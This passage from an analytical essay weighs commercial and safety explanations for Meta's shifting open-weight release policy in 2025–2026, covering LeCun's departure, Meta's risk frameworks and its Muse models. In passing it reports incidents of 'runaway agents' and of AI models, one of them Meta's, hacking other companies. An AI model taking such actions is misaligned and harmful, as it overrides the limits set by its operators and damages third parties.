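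The third explanation is that scientific dispute, and on this view LeCun would have left whether or not Meta kept releasing its weights. Oreskovic's newsletter presented AMI Labs as a bet against language models, and Smith's article on the fundraising contrasted LeCun's plans with Meta's turn towards more powerful language models. SiliconANGLE more cautiously called the dispute "perhaps related" to his decision. The dispute also accounts for much of the evidence behind the other two explanations. Once Meta had decided to catch up on language models, it gave money and authority to the people working on them, and a laboratory working on something else lost both.

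### What LeCun said himself

LeCun's announcement was warm, calling the creation of FAIR "my proudest non-technical accomplishment", as quoted by VCPost (2025). He thanked Zuckerberg, Cox and two other executives, according to exchange4media's *Yann LeCun to Exit Meta After 12-Year Tenure* (2025), whose list does not include Wang. He said he was setting up an independent company because many uses of the research lay outside Meta's business. He did not mention closed models. This alone proves little, because he was arranging a partnership with Meta and had good reason to be polite.

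He was much less polite in a Financial Times interview published in early January 2026, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* relays. He said of Llama 4's benchmark scores that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. This goes further than the known case, in which Meta had entered a specially tuned chat version on LMArena. However, LeCun was not on the team and had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been passing on what colleagues told him.

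LeCun said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. His account supports the view that Llama 4's failure led to the reorganisation, but not the view that it led Meta to withhold weights.

LeCun also described Wang as "inexperienced" in research, and complained that Meta's product teams had chosen safe, proven ideas over FAIR's new ones. He called the new recruits "completely LLM-pilled", meaning wholly committed to large language models. He suspected that people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex [Wang]", wanted him to stop calling those models a dead end, and said that staying had become "politically difficult".

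LeCun gave WIRED a simpler explanation in March, saying that Meta had to catch up with the industry on language models, "which is not my interest". He said he had told Zuckerberg that he could develop world models "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", and that Zuckerberg had replied that they could work together.

LeCun does not name closed models as a reason for leaving in any of these accounts. He might have been holding back in November, but by January he was willing to accuse his former colleagues of misleading the public and criticise Wang by name. A complaint about closed weights would have been milder than either and would have suited his reputation. Meta had not yet announced a closed flagship when he gave those interviews. By July 2026 it had launched Muse Spark, and LeCun still talked about world models when he explained his exit on stage in Paris, according to Dina.

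### Why the exit is weak evidence about release policy

People worried about the dangers of AI had their own reason to be interested in LeCun's departure. *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, noted that some safety advocates consider the open release he championed too risky. He had long dismissed their fears of catastrophe, and he continued to do so after leaving Meta. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, that the recent incidents with runaway agents were "totally preventable", and that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". She observes that, of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, only LeCun is not deeply concerned about the risks.

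Yann LeCun's complaint about Meta in January counts slightly against the view that the company retreated from open weights over safety. He objected that its new staff believed language models would lead to superintelligence, but did not accuse them of being afraid of it. If Meta had grown cautious and LeCun, its leading sceptic, had left over it, he would have had every reason to say so, since he freely criticises other companies for talking about extinction. The evidence is weak because he was so far from the Llama work that he may not have heard how Zuckerberg and Wang discussed releases.

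LeCun's departure is weak evidence about why Meta retreated from open weights, because it was about equally likely under any of the explanations. Whether Meta closed its models to make money or because it feared misuse, he would probably have left, since the company was also concentrating on language models, cutting FAIR and promoting people who disagreed with him. Those reasons to leave would have existed even if Meta had gone on publishing every model it trained.

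Zuckerberg decided on releases, and he remained at Meta after LeCun left. The talks about a closed model came four months before LeCun announced his departure. When Meta began publishing weights again in August 2026, LeCun had been gone for more than seven months.

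## The view that Meta had come to take the risks seriously, tested by its 2026 releases

Siegler and others treated the safety sentence in Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter as a convenient excuse. But Meta had allowed for safety exceptions to open-sourcing before Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. In 2024, while Llama was doing well, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it might not be safe to open-source AI after a significant change in its capabilities, as Nolan recalled when the letter came out. In February 2025, Meta published rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release.

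### The rules Meta set itself

Meta (2025) called these rules its Frontier AI Framework. They start from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, or a small group with little training making a known biological weapon. Meta tests whether a model has the abilities needed for such a scenario and gives it one of three ratings:

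- **Moderate.** The model would not help significantly, and Meta can release it.
- **High.** The model would help significantly, though not enough to make the scenario possible. Only a core research team may use it until Meta has reduced the risk to moderate.
- **Critical.** The scenario would not happen without this particular model, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops developing it.

The framework gives only limited support to the safety explanation. It sets no numerical limits, because Meta thought the available tests were too crude for them, so senior managers had to judge each case. In the same document, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", so it did not yet see the rules as a reason to stop. A high rating would also have kept a model out of Meta's own products, so it can't by itself explain why Meta would offer a model through its assistant but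 keep the weights private.

One possible explanation is that a model's rating depends on how Meta releases it. Under the 2025 framework, evaluators already had to consider the planned form of release, and the second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, explains how. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can try to trick it through their requests. For an open-weight model, Meta also considers attackers who can retrain it, and trains the model further in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. A model could therefore pass the assessment for a closed release but fail it for an open-weight one.

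The second version is stricter in some ways. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario to be rated high or critical, and Meta added loss of human control over AI to the dangers it tests for. Meta also now compares each danger with a world without general-purpose AI, which makes it harder to excuse a model on the grounds that similar ones are already available.

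In other ways it is looser. The instruction for a high rating changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a critical one from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The first change is smaller than it looks, since the old rules also called for reducing such a model's risk to moderate. Meta also dropped the sentence about continuing to release models openly.

### Who thought caution was the motive

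People could think Meta was right to be careful without believing that this was why it closed its models. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, published in the week of the letter, quoted the line about being careful and commented, "That, at least, is true." The rest of the article argued that Zuckerberg did not understand what superintelligence would be, since he offered smart glasses while other AI executives talked about curing cancer. It also said that in 2014 he had told Elon Musk that talk about the dangers of superintelligence didn't make much sense. If Transformer is right about him, he probably didn't give up a popular policy out of fear of superintelligence.

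Martin Mawyer, president of the Christian Action Network, an American conservative group, thought Meta had retreated out of caution. In *Open-Source AGI Fantasy Is Ending. Meta Just Proved It*, published on 23 December 2025, he argued that companies rarely abandon a position they have defended for years unless the risks "are no longer theoretical". He did not claim that Meta had listened to warnings like his, but he thought its behaviour was an admission that they were right.

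Companies also abandon positions that cost them money, which Mawyer does not consider. The December reports on Avocado gave commercial reasons for the change and said only that the model might be closed, but Mawyer treated its closure as confirmed.

In April 2026, Siegler gave slightly more credence to safety as a reason for withholding AI work than he had the previous summer. He wrote that AI companies withhold their best work under "the blanket of safety", but called this rationale "undoubtedly at least partially legitimate".

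Few others argued that fear of AI had changed Meta's approach, perhaps because people who worry about AI were less invested in the question than their opponents assumed. In August 2026, Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, observed that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral". Alexander was neutral too. He expected closed models to remain about six months ahead of the best open one, which would leave some time to prepare, and he expected governments to act after the first serious misuse. He also noted that Meta and more than a hundred other companies had signed a letter supporting open weights the month before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta had become afraid of them.

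### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its assistant, Meta AI. Selected users also got a private preview of the model's API, which lets other software use the model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Quartz reported that Meta kept the architecture and code private but hoped to open-source future versions. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, presented the revised framework and a safety report on the model.

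Shortly before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* cited sources who said Wang planned to keep some of the largest models proprietary. Axios thought the plan looked like "a hedge", open enough to attract developers but closed where Meta believed its biggest models gave it an edge.

Muse Spark is a difficult case for the safety explanation. It ranked fourth on one index by Meta's own figures, with 52 points to the leaders' 57, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). A model that trails the leaders is less likely to bring new dangers, although publishing its weights could still have given people a stronger model than any they could already download.

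Meta might still have wanted time to test the first model from a new laboratory, especially under rules that disregard what other companies have released. That would justify a delay, and Meta said it hoped to publish later versions.

### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an upgrade on 9 July for tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. On 10 August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of distributing AI widely, and Meta began publishing weights again.

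In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg described "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He was surprised that the talk of so many AI developers was "filled with doom", and he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks".

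He had given safety as a reason to be careful about publishing in the 2025 letter, but now he gave it as a reason to spread the technology, much as he had in 2024. He did accept one new check, under which Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. But he warned that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership.

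Muse Glimmer, which Meta published that day, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta also promised the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. She suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and give governments a reason to support it. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) likewise presented the change as a new start for a struggling strategy.

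Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, did not credit Meta with caution. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought it or anyone else "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Aguirre wanted governments to arrange a pause in the development of advanced AI. He objected to building such systems at all, so keeping the weights private would not have satisfied him.

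Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI was important, saying people would need it to defend themselves against hacking. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed.

Meta announced more open releases after one of its own models carried out an attack in the hacking incidents. If caution had been driving its release policy, the attack would have been an obvious reason to publish less. However, Glimmer is a small model, and the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 took another two months to appear.

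### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang considered better than any current Chinese model. The company had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, but it still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

Muse Wonder, known inside Meta as Watermelon, followed on 12 October. Wang said it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding, financial and legal work. Developers could use it through Meta's API and coding tool, and it would power the paid version of the Muse agent. Constantin noted that Meta had not said that day whether it would publish the weights.

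Wang soon gave a general answer. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Security could mean preventing misuse or keeping Meta's methods from competitors, and performance could mean that the model is too valuable to give away or that it works best on Meta's own systems.

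On 15 October, three days after launching Wonder, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, the model it had promised in August, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the larger of the two Llama 4 models Meta had published, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta advertised in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it runs on two Apple desktop computers. In 2025 Zuckerberg had told investors that some models were becoming too big for most people to use.

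Meta gave this version extra safety training because it was publishing the weights. It said the model met the framework's thresholds for release, put detailed results in the documentation and promised a full report. According to the documentation, as quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), the training should make the model harder to misuse when it runs without a finished product's filters. Lambert estimated that the training lowered the model's score on a widely used performance index by only one point. But people can remove such training from a model they have downloaded, so Meta's tests of what the model can do after retraining matter more than its refusals.

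The Muse Model License is much stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert lists four main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model.
- Users must follow a policy on acceptable uses.
- The terms also cover modified versions and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether people can safely use those outputs to train other models.

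The acceptable use policy can serve safety, but the revenue condition serves Meta's business. Lambert compared that condition to the terms other developers use to collect a share of revenue from companies that resell access to their models. He expected many users to ignore the licence, but thought it could still limit the model's adoption and was an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back developers.

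Lambert was otherwise impressed. On 17 October he called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and estimated that it and another new American release had roughly halved the gap with China. Muse Spark Open still trailed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Chinese open-weight models released in July and August. He placed Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

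### What the two explanations predicted

Apart from Siegler's forecasts, commentators did not say in advance what they expected Meta to do with each model. The predictions in this table follow from each explanation.

| Model | If Meta acted for commercial reasons | If Meta acted out of caution | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Closed, as a new flagship that Meta might sell | Closed for testing, then open unless tests found a danger | Closed |
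| Muse Glimmer, August | Open, to attract developers at little cost | Open, because it is small | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder, October | Closed, as the most valuable model | Closed, as the most capable model | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2, October | Open once Meta had something better to sell, with commercial conditions | Open after safety training and tests | Open three days after Wonder, with both |

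Glimmer and Wonder are very weak evidence that Meta had come to take the risks seriously, because commercial interest predicts the same decision. The most valuable model is usually also the most capable, and giving away a small one costs little money and adds little risk. Muse Spark 1.2 also fits both explanations. The extra training suggests that Meta took misuse seriously enough to do some work on it, but a company interested only in money might do the same to avoid a scandal.

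The timing of Meta's August promise makes it less of a problem for the commercial explanation, even though Meta was offering to give away the best model it then sold. The Information reported that month that Meta was aiming to have Watermelon ready by October, so Meta could expect to have a better product by the time it published version 1.2, and it did. Still, the commercial explanation deserves only modest credit for fitting these decisions, because it treats closing a model as a way to sell it and opening one as a way to attract developers, and so can fit almost any decision.

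The EU's AI Act may give Meta another motive to publish its models, since it exempts genuinely open models from some of the required documentation. Kitson thought Meta's strategy fitted this. But the exemption doesn't cover models that the law classes as a systemic risk, and Constantin expected that to include frontier models, so it gives Meta little reason to publish its larger ones.

### Whether Meta sorted its models by risk

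Muse Spark Open is more capable than any model Meta had in 2025, including Behemoth and the early version of Avocado, so if those models had been too dangerous to publish, it should have been as well.

A defender of the safety explanation can reply that the danger of publishing a model depends on what people can already download. By October 2026 they could download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so a somewhat weaker model from Meta added little danger. Wonder would have been well ahead of any open model in Lambert's comparison. A company that sorted its models by risk would publish the weaker model and withhold Wonder.

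This is a good defence of the October decisions, but it is less certain for April. SemiAnalysis's comparison showed two Chinese open-weight models beating Muse Spark on most benchmarks, so publishing its weights would have added little. But all three models came out at about the same time, and Meta may have had to decide before people could download the Chinese models. The defence also relies on a comparison with other available models, which Meta's own revised framework discourages because it measures danger against a world without general-purpose AI.

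Wang's explanation suggests a simpler rule, that Meta keeps its most advanced models closed. For Wonder, this rule gives the same result as sorting by risk. It also accounts for Muse Spark, which was Meta's best model in April, without assuming anything about how dangerous the model was.

The idea that Meta sorted its models by risk also can't explain the July 2025 talks about replacing the weak Behemoth with a closed model. Caution could still have shaped Meta's plans for later models, and the 2024 podcast and the first framework are evidence that the company had considered it.

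Meta's revised framework commits it to publishing a safety report for every frontier release, open or closed. If a report rated Wonder's risk as moderate when the model was available only through Meta's API but high with its weights published, that would be much stronger evidence of caution than Wang's brief reference to security.
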